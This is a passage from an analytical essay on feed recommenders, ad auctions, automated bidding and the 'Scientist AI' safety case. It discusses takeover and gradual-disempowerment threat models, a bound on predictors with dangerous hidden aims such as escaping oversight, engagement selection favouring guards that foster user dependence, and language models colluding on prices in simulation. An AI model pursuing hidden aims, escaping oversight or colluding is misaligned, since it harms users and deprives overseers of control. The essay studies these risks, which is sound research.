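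Designers can also limit how far ahead part of the system plans. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining a model of the user's interests that looks only one step ahead with models for other groups, such as content creators, that may use reinforcement learning.

The penalties in the 2022 paper give the recommender an incentive to hold people's preferences near some standard, and a strong penalty could lead it to work against changes that people would welcome. A path-specific objective gives it no incentive to push preferences in either direction, but the recommender can still change people a lot. If post A slowly makes readers more anxious, the toy feed still shows A, because anxiety doesn't enter the calculation. The short-horizon recommender in the simulation on a circle also moved its users without any incentive to do so.

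The method requires decisions that the data can't settle. Someone has to decide which aspects of a person are delicate, and it may be hard to distinguish a belief that the system should leave alone from an interest that it should follow. Someone also has to specify what would have happened without interference. The baseline could be random posts, a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app, and people's political views might drift left, right or towards the extremes under any of them. Choosing a baseline can therefore involve a political judgment even though it looks like a technical decision.

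An objective that ignores the effects of recommendations on a user's interests also makes a recommender less useful. Someone may want the recommender to change them, for instance by getting them interested in mathematics, and a recommender trained on that objective can't plan for this.

The remedy covers only the objective designers apply it to. A company that chose between two such policies by live experiment could still keep the one that happened to change its users in a profitable way.

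## Ad auctions and automated bidding

Most feeds also contain advertisements, which platforms choose by auction. The auction ranks ads with a formula much like the one that ranks posts, but an ad's score also depends on how much the advertiser bids for a click. Many advertisers now leave the bidding to software that adjusts its bids based on the results of earlier ones.

### How one auction works

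When a page has room for an ad, the platform runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. In a common design, an ad's score is its bid per click times the predicted probability that the viewer will click. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest price per click that would have kept it in first place.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
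| X | $2.00 | 1% | 0.020 |
| Y | $0.50 | 5% | 0.025 |

Y wins, although X bid four times as much. Y needs a score of 0.020 to match X, so it pays 0.020/0.05 = $0.40 per click. If the forecasts are right, the platform earns about $20 per thousand showings.

Advertisers' bids act as weights in the auction's ranking formula, whereas in a feed, staff decide how many likes a reply is worth. If advertiser X bids four times as much per click as advertiser Y, one expected click on X's ad counts as much as four on Y's.

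The forecasts affect the price as well as the ranking, so calibration matters. Suppose only 3% of people would click on Y's ad, not the forecast 5%. With an accurate forecast, Y would score 0.015, and X would win and pay 0.015/0.01 = $1.50 per click, or $15 per thousand showings. With the mistaken forecast, Y wins and pays $0.40 for each of 30 clicks, or $12 per thousand showings. Because of the overestimate, the wrong ad wins and the platform loses a fifth of its revenue.

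An accurate predictor usually raises revenue, but some errors raise it too. Suppose the forecast for Y is right and the predictor gives X a 1.2% chance of a click instead of 1%. X's score rises to 0.024, which still loses, but Y now pays $0.48 per click. Training on log loss doesn't reward this mistake. But a company that compared predictors by their revenue in live experiments could keep one that overrates runners-up, at least until advertisers lowered their bids in response.

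Real formulas have more terms. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta multiplies the bid by the estimated chance of the action the advertiser wants, such as a click, and adds a score for the ad's quality. Meta's machine learning controls all three numbers, including the bid, and advertisers can't see any of them.

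### Software that sets the bids

*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru et al., 2024), a survey by Google researchers, describes three kinds of automated bidder. One bids for as many clicks as possible within a daily budget. Another bids for as many sales or sign-ups as possible while keeping their average cost at or below a target. A third also accounts for how much money each sale brings in.

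The software starts with an estimate, v, of what each chance to show the ad is worth. This usually comes from a model that engineers have trained in advance on data from many advertisers. The software then bids m × v, where m is a multiplier that applies to every auction. As spending comes in, it updates the multiplier:

new m = old m × exp(−η × (spending − target spending))

The step size η determines how strongly the software reacts. The rule comes from *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023; revised March 2026), a simulation study. Rawat's version divides v by a number instead of multiplying it, but produces the same bids.

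Suppose a shop sets a one-day budget of $240. The target is $10 an hour, η is 0.05, and the multiplier starts at 1.

| Hour | Multiplier | Bid for a click worth $1.00 | Spending | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | $1.00 | $14 | 1.000 × e^(−0.20) = 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.819 | $0.82 | $11 | 0.819 × e^(−0.05) = 0.779 |
| 3 | 0.779 | $0.78 | $7 | 0.779 × e^(0.15) = 0.905 |

The software overspends in the first two hours, so it lowers its bids. In the third hour a rival starts bidding more. The shop wins fewer auctions and spends only $7, so the software raises its bids again.

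A cost target works similarly, but it applies to the average cost, so the software may pay more than the target for some sales. If the target is $20 per sale and some sales are available for $12, the software can buy an equal number at $28 and still average $20. Aggarwal and colleagues write the best bid as (τ + 1/α) × v, where v is the chance of a sale, τ is the target and α measures how tightly the target binds. In this example, τ is $20 and 1/α is $8, so the software would bid $0.56 to show the ad to someone with a 2% chance of buying. If the average cost rises above the target, the software lowers its bids.

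These rules can work very well. Aggarwal and colleagues report a proof about a rule closely related to the budget rule, for auctions where bidding an item's true value is the best strategy and conditions stay stable. The rule's total shortfall relative to a bidder who knew every price in advance grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions. With a hundred times as many auctions, the limit on the total shortfall is ten times as high, so the limit per auction falls to a tenth.

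### What the bidder adapts to

A frozen ranker keeps the same policy when its choices start to have different effects, but an automated bidder adjusts. If competition doubles the price of clicks, the shop's software at first spends too fast, then lowers its multiplier until spending is back on target, without any retraining. By the adaptation test, this is evidence that the bidder has a goal of spending the budget evenly.

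The rule adapts only to the kinds of change its designers allowed for, a weakness it shares with the thermostat that Kenton and colleagues discuss. If higher bids somehow led to less spending, the rule would still lower its bids when it overspent, and so spend even more.

The bidding rule also keeps adjusting when its bids make no difference. If the platform charged the shop $14 an hour regardless of the bid, the multiplier would fall by 18% every hour and reach 0.14 after ten hours. A mouse would have no reason to change its choices if they had stopped affecting what happened to it. The rule and the engineers who maintain it, taken together, pass the test more fully, because the engineers would replace a rule that had stopped working.

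A bidder that has only a budget adapts to spending but not to clicks. If the model that supplies v badly overrated the shop's ad, the bidder would still spend the money evenly, on people who never click. A bidder with a cost target would correct for this, because its multiplier also depends on sales.

Either kind of bidder can only choose a bid for each auction, and its horizon is typically a day or the length of a campaign. No sequence of bids could stop the shop from ending the campaign. The rule also needs hardly any intelligence, since one line of arithmetic lets it adapt, which a large engagement predictor can't do once training has stopped.

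### How much of advertising is automated

Ad platforms have been automating more than bidding. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), an advertiser using Advantage+, Meta's automated campaigns, supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of materials, and Meta's system determines who sees which version of the ad, where, and at what price.

Meta's software also increasingly helps make the ads. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports new tools for writing text and testing ads. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a studio that can turn one video into several by changing its length, captions or final scene.

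Having many versions of an ad is useful because Meta has changed how it targets ads. Advertisers used to aim a fixed ad at a chosen group. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), a newer system called Andromeda encourages them to upload a variety of ads for a broad audience, and Meta's AI matches the ads to people. One agency's client asked for 300 versions of an ad, and the job grew to 1,000 once staff planned for different types of customer.

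Advertising is not yet fully automated. Mark Zuckerberg has said advertisers will one day only need to enter a card number and a business goal, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that this could happen by the end of 2026. Media buyers who spoke to Marketing Brew expected it to take much longer. Some complained that Meta had switched on new features without telling them, and one said most of his clients were worried about the legal risks of AI-generated images.

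Even partial automation gives the system more ways to affect people. A bidder that can only adjust its price cannot change how people respond to an ad. Software that can also write ten versions of the ad and keep the one that produces the most sales selects messages for their effect on people, much as a company does when it chooses a version of a feed by live experiment.

### Ads that reach one group more than another

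Auctions can also affect people in ways no advertiser asked for. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to find out who would see them. The ads they compared had the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them had to arise after the advertiser had set them up.

Identical ads went to an audience that was more than 55% male when the budget was very low and less than 45% male when it was high. A bidding rule could produce this difference. Suppose, in a simplified market, that other advertisers pay $8 per thousand showings to reach men and $12 to reach women. An advertiser whose low budget has pushed its bid down to $10 reaches only men. With a larger budget, it could bid $13 and reach both.

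The content of the ad mattered more. An ad for bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and one for cosmetics an audience over 90% female. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

Ali and colleagues also ran ads with images so transparent that people saw a blank white square, although software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these ads differently depending on the hidden image. Viewers couldn't have caused the difference by reacting to a picture they couldn't see, so it probably came from Facebook's automatic estimate of who would find the ad relevant.

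Later audits found similar patterns. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) cites several that found skew by race and gender in Meta's delivery of housing and job ads, even when the target audiences were balanced. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied a real Google Search campaign in which a US state agency advertised help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google showed the ads more often to users it had labelled male.

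A better predictor wouldn't necessarily remove the skew. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women would click on an ad for business grants. A perfectly accurate predictor gives the ad twice the score when the viewer is a man, so the ad wins more auctions to be shown to men. Corpus and Koenecke cite research that makes the same point, that equal delivery would reduce clicks even if the predictions were perfect. The forecasts can be neutral in the sense that log loss requires and still produce an outcome the advertiser was trying to avoid.

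As a remedy, under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta added another feedback loop that compares the people who have seen a housing ad with those who were eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the bid to close the gap. Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without this system. The gap by race was above 10 percentage points in all 18 tests without it and below 10 in all 18 with it. But across all their tests, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost per person reached by 12%.

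Meta also applies the system voluntarily to job and credit ads. In a smaller test with a single ad, the gap stayed above 10 points whether the auditors labelled the ad as a job ad or a credit ad.

The new target is itself a proxy because it counts showings rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. Advertisers can get more control by running a separate campaign for each group. Google doesn't let advertisers target people whose gender it hasn't inferred, so the state agency used a version of this method designed to include them. This version reduced the skew and cost less than more detailed targeting would have.

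### Bidders that learn to keep prices low

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so bidders profit if they all bid low. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulated two bidders who repeatedly compete for an item worth 1 to each of them. Both used Q-learning and kept no record of past auctions except an estimate of what each possible bid earns.

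Bids could rise in steps of 0.05, so competitive bidders would both bid 0.95. Over 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, the average bid settled at 0.24. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, the same software learned to bid competitively.

Nobody had programmed the bidders to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate. If both bid 0.20, each wins half the time and earns 0.40 per auction on average. A bidder that tries 0.25 wins every time and earns 0.75, so it keeps bidding 0.25 until its rival, which now earns nothing, tries a different bid. In a first-price auction, a bidder earns the most by barely outbidding its rival, so the higher bidder lowers its bid towards its rival's, and the two often end up at the same low bid again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no reason to lower its bid.

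Competition returned when both bidders were given the lowest bid that would have won. If both move from 0.30 to 0.40 without this information, each still has a high estimate for 0.30 and soon returns to it. With the information, the software can calculate that 0.30 would now lose every auction, and it lowers the estimate. Google began giving buyers this information in 2019, when it switched its display-ad auctions to the first-price format.

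The result may not apply to most real ad auctions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) points out that the result comes from specific versions of Q-learning, with identical bidders. Rawat varied ten features of a similar simulation and found that the auction format made almost no difference to revenue, while the number of bidders mattered much more. Major platforms also mostly use bidders that pace a budget. When Rawat simulated such bidders, first-price auctions earned more than second-price ones.

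Budget pacing can also look like collusion. Suppose two advertisers each have $300 to spend on 1,000 items that they value at $1 apiece. Their budgets total $600, so the average price can't exceed $0.60, however hard they compete. Rawat warns that a platform or regulator that mistook this for collusion could choose a remedy that makes matters worse.

Some evidence comes from outside ad auctions. Rawat cites a study in which the margins of German petrol stations rose by 9–28% after they adopted pricing software, though the data don't show which features of the software or market were responsible. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models setting prices in a simulated market charged more than the competitive level without being told to, and that small changes to their instructions changed the outcome substantially.

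### Whose goal the market serves

An advertiser wants sales, the platform wants revenue, and the predictor is trained only for accuracy. The person who sees the ad doesn't bid, so their interests affect Meta's auction only through Meta's estimates of the ad's quality and whether they will act on it. Sun describes a similar division in online shopping, where a buyer, the buyer's AI assistant and the shop each pursue a different objective.

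The division is less clear when one company runs most of the parts. Meta sets bids for advertisers in auctions whose proceeds it keeps, and it doesn't report the individual bids. An advertiser therefore can't easily check whether the bidding system is optimizing for the advertiser's goal or Meta's.

Even when each bidder adjusts its bids only to its own spending, the market as a whole can move towards high liquid welfare. Economists calculate this by taking the smaller of each advertiser's budget and the value of the ads it won, then adding up these amounts. Rawat cites a proof that a group of budget-pacing bidders will reach at least half of the highest possible total, even if their bids never settle down. No bidder's rule includes that total, and the auction helps produce it by giving each space to the ad with the highest score.

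A market can also produce a result without being directed at it. If women became cheaper to reach than men, low-budget ads would go mostly to women, and nothing in the auction would push the audience back towards men. The skew Ali and colleagues found at low budgets is therefore better explained as a by-product of looking for cheap showings than as a goal of the market.

The two Q-learning bidders are harder to classify. When one of them raises a low price by trying a higher bid, the pair tends to return to low bids, as if defending the low price. But the pair doesn't reach low prices in a second-price auction, where they would be just as profitable for it. This suggests that the low bids result more from how the software learns in one auction format than from any pursuit of joint profit.

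Testing the bidders separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that the same software is very good at finding the most profitable response to an opponent with a fixed strategy.

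## What having no goals must mean for the safety argument

The case for Scientist AI also starts from one part, the predictor, and has to reach a conclusion about whole systems and the people who use them. It depends on four claims:

1. An AI can take control away from people only if it has intelligence, affordances and goals.
2. A model trained only to fit evidence has no goals.
3. People can build a useful system around such a model without giving the system hidden goals.
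4. Developers will build and use systems of this kind instead of more agentic ones.

If the first two claims are true, the predictor will not try to take control. It will make the world much safer only if the other two are also true. Bengio and colleagues argue for the first two, but only express hope for the last, that researchers, developers and policymakers will choose the safer path.

### Harm without goals

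If recommenders have no goals, then X's ranked feed shifted some users' political views without preferring any outcome. This is compatible with the claim that an AI needs goals to take control, because X could have switched the feed off at any time. But it counts against the broader idea that only an AI with goals can have large effects that nobody chose.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such effects could end in catastrophe, because people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes without any AI seeking power. David Krueger, a co-author, also proposed one version of the three-condition argument, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

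Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But they think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore need people as workers and customers, and states need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, firms and states could neglect people with much less harm to themselves.

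An honest predictor could speed this up. Suppose a hundred firms each use one to estimate how likely it is that replacing their support staff with AI would cut costs. It correctly gives each firm a probability of 90%, and most of them go ahead. None of the predictions is deceptive or serves a hidden aim, but thousands of people lose their wages, and with them some of their influence as workers and customers.

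Kulveit and colleagues use recommenders as an early example from culture. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. They worry that AI could remove this limit by creating and passing on ideas itself. They say that live experiments and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and they expect AI to find people's weaknesses more efficiently. They assert that content has become more addictive without measuring it. The experiments on real feeds show changes in engagement and attitudes, which is weaker evidence than a finding of addiction.

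### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He says the feedback in these scenarios always reinforces the danger, whereas real societies also resist through strikes, new laws and political movements. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

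This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends current trends. Recommenders and advertising have already met some of the resistance he has in mind. A legal settlement made Meta correct the delivery of its housing ads, and researchers built browser extensions that reorder X's feed.

But Jedlička overstates how far Kulveit and colleagues ignore opposition. They directly address whether people would notice and coordinate, and say people might fail to because each source of influence depends on the others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, while companies that profit from replacing workers spend some of that profit on changing the law and public opinion. Jedlička and Kulveit and colleagues disagree about how strong the resistance would be, but neither paper estimates it.

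Harm doesn't require an AI with goals in Jedlička's alternative either. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. If he is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely, but there is another way for things to go badly without a rogue AI.

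The argument's first claim is therefore most defensible when limited to loss of control to a misaligned system. Kulveit and colleagues also call the outcome they describe a loss of control, so anyone who says a goal-free AI can't cause one needs to specify which kind they mean.

### Conditions on the whole system

If recommenders do have goals, the engagement predictor is still the part that most plausibly has none, so the goals must come from the parts around it, such as the ranking formula or the choice between versions. "Goal-free" must then describe more than a trained model. The parts of a recommender suggest five conditions for being goal-free, which the table compares with the rules in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

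| Condition | Typical feed | Rules for Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence fixes the training target | Roughly true of the predictor | Required |
| Nobody selects versions by their effects | False, because of live experiments | Required for the predictor |
| No lasting memory of users and no long horizon | Usually false for memory; horizons vary | No memory in the predictor; no general limit on the system |
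| An explicit, audited rule makes the choices | True of some formulas, in part | Required |
| Some account of operators and competition | Missing | Outside the guarantee |

The Scientist AI rules require more than an accuracy-based loss, because a model that accurately predicts human writing may learn to imitate human aims. The design therefore labels most text as a record that somebody said something. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The training data record that the company said this, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe.

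A similar distinction applies to a feed's logs, because a record that someone watched a video for ten minutes doesn't prove the video was worth watching.

The Scientist AI rule against selection by effects covers only the predictor. To describe a whole system, the rule has to cover every part the company updates, including the ranking weights. This would rule out much of how companies now improve their feeds.

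**No lasting memory and no long horizon.** The Scientist AI predictor must be stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier questions. A recommender can easily meet this condition without changing much. An engagement predictor with fixed weights is still stateless when the app stores each reader's last fifty reactions and sends them with every question. The guardrail in the 2026 paper can also receive a history of earlier questions. A useful condition would limit what the whole system stores about a person and the time horizon of its choice rule.

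A choice rule can be explicit and audited without being a good one. X has published its weights, and someone could audit them, but they still favour whatever people will reply to or copy. An auditor would need a standard for which aims are acceptable and evidence of what the rule does when millions of people use the system.

An honest predictor can help someone who wants to do harm, and the paper excludes such misuse from its guarantee. The paper also leaves open what happens when several predictors interact, which matters because interacting bidders learned to keep prices low.

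Lu and Bengio say that the system under examination may be a model alone or an agent with its own surrounding code, and that either can become a component of a larger system. For a feed, the system could be the predictor alone, the predictor and the formula, or both of these together with retraining and live experiments. Finding that the predictor is goal-free doesn't establish that the larger systems are. Lu and Bengio therefore want independent checks, monitoring and limits on permissions around a predictor like Scientist AI.

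The first two conditions keep goals out of the predictor. The next two limit and expose the goals of whatever uses the predictor. The last condition is needed even if no part has a hidden goal, because the hundred firms could have met the other four and still put the same people out of work.

### How the safety bound works

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* supports the claim that training won't produce a predictor with dangerous hidden aims by bounding the probability that it does. The predictor's designers first choose a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare two deployments, one in which the predictor answers questions behind its guardrail and one in which it never answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if answering raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, A_safe.

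The proof sorts all possible predictors into "loss bands", groups whose members score about equally well on the training objective. Two numbers then matter:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that fraction within a band.

The theorem is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

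For example, suppose that at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 50 times as common within a band. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. This is because the overall chance is a weighted average of the chances in the separate bands, and an average can't exceed a limit that holds in every band.

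The result applies at every stage of training, even while the model is far from perfect. But the safety argument depends on the two numbers being small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In the paper's example, a predictor screens replies from a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. To cause H, the predictor would have to wrongly approve about 100 replies for each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

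The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that mistakes are independent. If one flaw, such as treating every affectionate reply as harmless, caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of predictors had that flaw, then 1% would be dangerous. The paper calls its figure illustrative and doesn't assume independence in the theorem. According to an appendix, dangerous predictors can also stop being rare if harmful errors line up with kinds of error that are common within a band. How often one flaw produces a whole pattern of harm is an empirical question that no one has yet answered for a real predictor.

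Researchers could test part of this by training many models and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, because dangerous predictors could be too rare or too well hidden for the search to find.

The paper also has a simpler fallback argument. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the Bayesian posterior, and deploying it would then be about as safe as deploying the posterior. This argument doesn't require a small C_bad, but it does require the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail.

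### Why selecting for engagement weakens the bound

The argument for a small C_bad is that nothing directs training towards dangerous predictors. The objective rewards a good fit to the evidence, so dangerous predictors can become more common within a band only if danger correlates with something training responds to, such as the size of the model's errors on certain questions.

Suppose a company trains many guards for the mental-health chatbot, all with about the same loss, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. The dangerous ones approve replies that make users dependent on the chatbot, so users stay longer. Selecting guards for engagement could therefore favor the dangerous ones, even though their loss doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

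If the company picks a guard at random, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.1%. If the company instead tests 100 guards on live users and keeps the one with the longest conversations, it keeps a dangerous guard whenever there is one among the 100. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, which is about 95 times the chance with a random pick. With 1,000 guards, the chance is about 63%.

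This case is extreme, because real engagement figures are noisy and safer guards would sometimes win. The effect also depends on the harm. Longer conversations are closely related to dependence, but they may have very little to do with whether a predictor would help a system copy itself to another server. If so, C_bad might stay small even with selection for engagement. The company would need evidence that C_bad stays small, because it could no longer argue that training contains no signal about consequences.

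The inequality would still be true, but a larger C_bad would make the limit less useful. More training would also reduce the problem if it brought every candidate close to the posterior, because the candidates would then make nearly the same decisions and the company would have little to select between. Companies have imperfect models, though, and engagement has more influence over those.

A company could avoid all this by training the predictor according to the rules and tuning only the scaffold for engagement. C_bad would stay the same because the predictor would. But the theorem covers a predictor behind a particular guardrail, and a scaffold that chooses whichever replies keep people talking is a different system, so the bound, though still valid, would provide little information about the product.

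### Harms outside the bound

The bound covers predictors that are dangerous because they depart from the honest posterior in a coordinated way, but it gives no protection when accurate predictions lead to harm. Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected replies, and the angriest posts do get the most replies. A better predictor would identify those posts more reliably. If their combined effect counted as H, the posterior itself could be dangerous, and so could most predictors with a low loss. R_shell would then be close to 1, and the theorem's upper bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor would be about 100%.

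A guardrail could block some of these posts, but its rule is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option. That makes sense for a system that answers scientific questions. A feed that withholds one post shows another instead, so either choice influences the reader. The feed's designers would have to choose a baseline for comparison, as they would for a path-specific objective.

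The guarantee also does not cover uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. Many small errors in a feed could therefore do a lot of harm without contradicting the theorem.

The guarantee also applies to only one predictor at a time. Suppose some harm has a 1% chance of happening if nobody deploys a system, and 50 companies each deploy one that adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Each company would stay under a threshold of 0.2. But if the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, and the chance of harm goes from 1% to about 60%.

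Designers could try to include slow harms by choosing a broader H. In one of the paper's examples, the system helps someone, possibly an outsider, gather too much wealth, computing power or political influence. This overlaps with what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but people could also lose influence to many separate firms and systems. Whatever event the designers choose, the explanation for why dangerous predictors are rare still assumes that the harm needs coordinated errors.

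### Agency in degrees

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree, which would avoid the question of whether a system is goal-free at all. It names four features that make a system more agentic: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as though it were pursuing an objective, and planning over a long period.

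An ordinary feed has a lot of the first three features. Its operator decides that a reply counts as much as ten likes, and the software chooses the posts and shows them directly to users. It has very little of the fourth feature, planning, if its formula counts only the next reaction. YouTube's reinforcement learner planned more because it counted rewards over several hours. Comparing the two systems by these features describes their difference better than saying that both have goals.

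Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree when they discuss how to make agents less dangerous. They suggest narrowing an agent's knowledge, reducing the range of its actions and shortening its planning horizon. Each could help even if the agent's goals stayed the same.

The usual reply is that even a small amount of goal-directedness can matter. If a feed chooses between two equally engaging articles a million times and picks one political side's article 51% of the time, that side gets 20,000 more showings than the other. A more capable system might also find a way to turn a slight preference into a large effect, so Scientist AI's designers want training to add no preference at all.

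However, the 51% feed is influential mainly because it makes a million choices. Someone who thinks having goals is a matter of degree can accept the example and conclude that small preferences need closer scrutiny in systems with wide reach. This view therefore has to consider goals and affordances together, and it needs thresholds that nobody has yet established.

The 2026 bound limits the probability that a predictor adds more than a chosen amount of risk, so it does not show that the predictor has zero agency. Designers can make A_safe stricter, but then more predictors count as dangerous, and R_shell may rise.

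### The pressure to turn tools into agents

The claim that developers will choose less agentic systems faces an older objection. In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents are more intelligent than tools and outcompete them economically.

The economic argument is that people want results more than advice, and that requiring a person to approve each action slows everything down. If human oversight takes half the time needed for a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Human approval would slow a feed much more. If a reader scrolls past 200 posts a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds to approve each one, the reviewer spends about 33 minutes a day on that reader alone.

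Branwen cites YouTube's move from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning as an example. He quotes a 2019 talk in which its lead author called the change the site's largest launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". This is good evidence that YouTube saw a commercial advantage in looking beyond the next click.

Branwen doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. He assumes, without documentation, that Google constantly runs live experiments on it to increase usage, which would make it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. If he is right, Karnofsky's main example of a tool has the same problem as a feed, because the route calculation may have no goal but the process that updates the product does.

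The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose it needs to find a cutoff among 1,024 ordered values, and can ask whether any value is above or below it. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, it finds the cutoff in ten questions. A system that receives answers about randomly chosen values usually needs hundreds. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing and behave like a tool, so it should never perform worse than a tool if it has enough data to learn when to do that.

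But his list of useful "actions" is very broad. It includes a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process, which has no obvious connection to having goals for the world. A predictor can take many of these actions without having any goal for what its answers cause.

The 2026 paper makes a similar reply, allowing the scaffold to search the web, query databases and run other tools for the predictor. A learned component may choose which tool to use, as long as its success is measured by better predictions and not by effects on the world. Such a component could use the ten-question method, because it would gain equally from either answer. Separating prediction from effects on the world is harder when asking a question means experimenting on people. A feed that shows someone an unfamiliar topic to learn about their interests may also change those interests.

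This reply addresses much of the argument about intelligence but less of the economic argument. The paper acknowledges that training the predictor on live interaction and its results would bring back the pressure its design is meant to exclude. A competitor could train its predictor that way and might gain users. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Branwen lists as an opposing view, argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. YouTube's experience is some evidence against this for recommenders, but it doesn't settle the question for scientific or medical AI, where customers may pay more for an accurate answer than for a system that acts.

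Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters can slow the shift towards agents. Meta's correction for housing ads shows that a legal settlement can get a company to adopt a system that makes its product more expensive to use. The auditors could measure who saw those ads, but a ban on selecting models by their effects would be harder to enforce, because auditors can't tell from a finished model how the company chose it.
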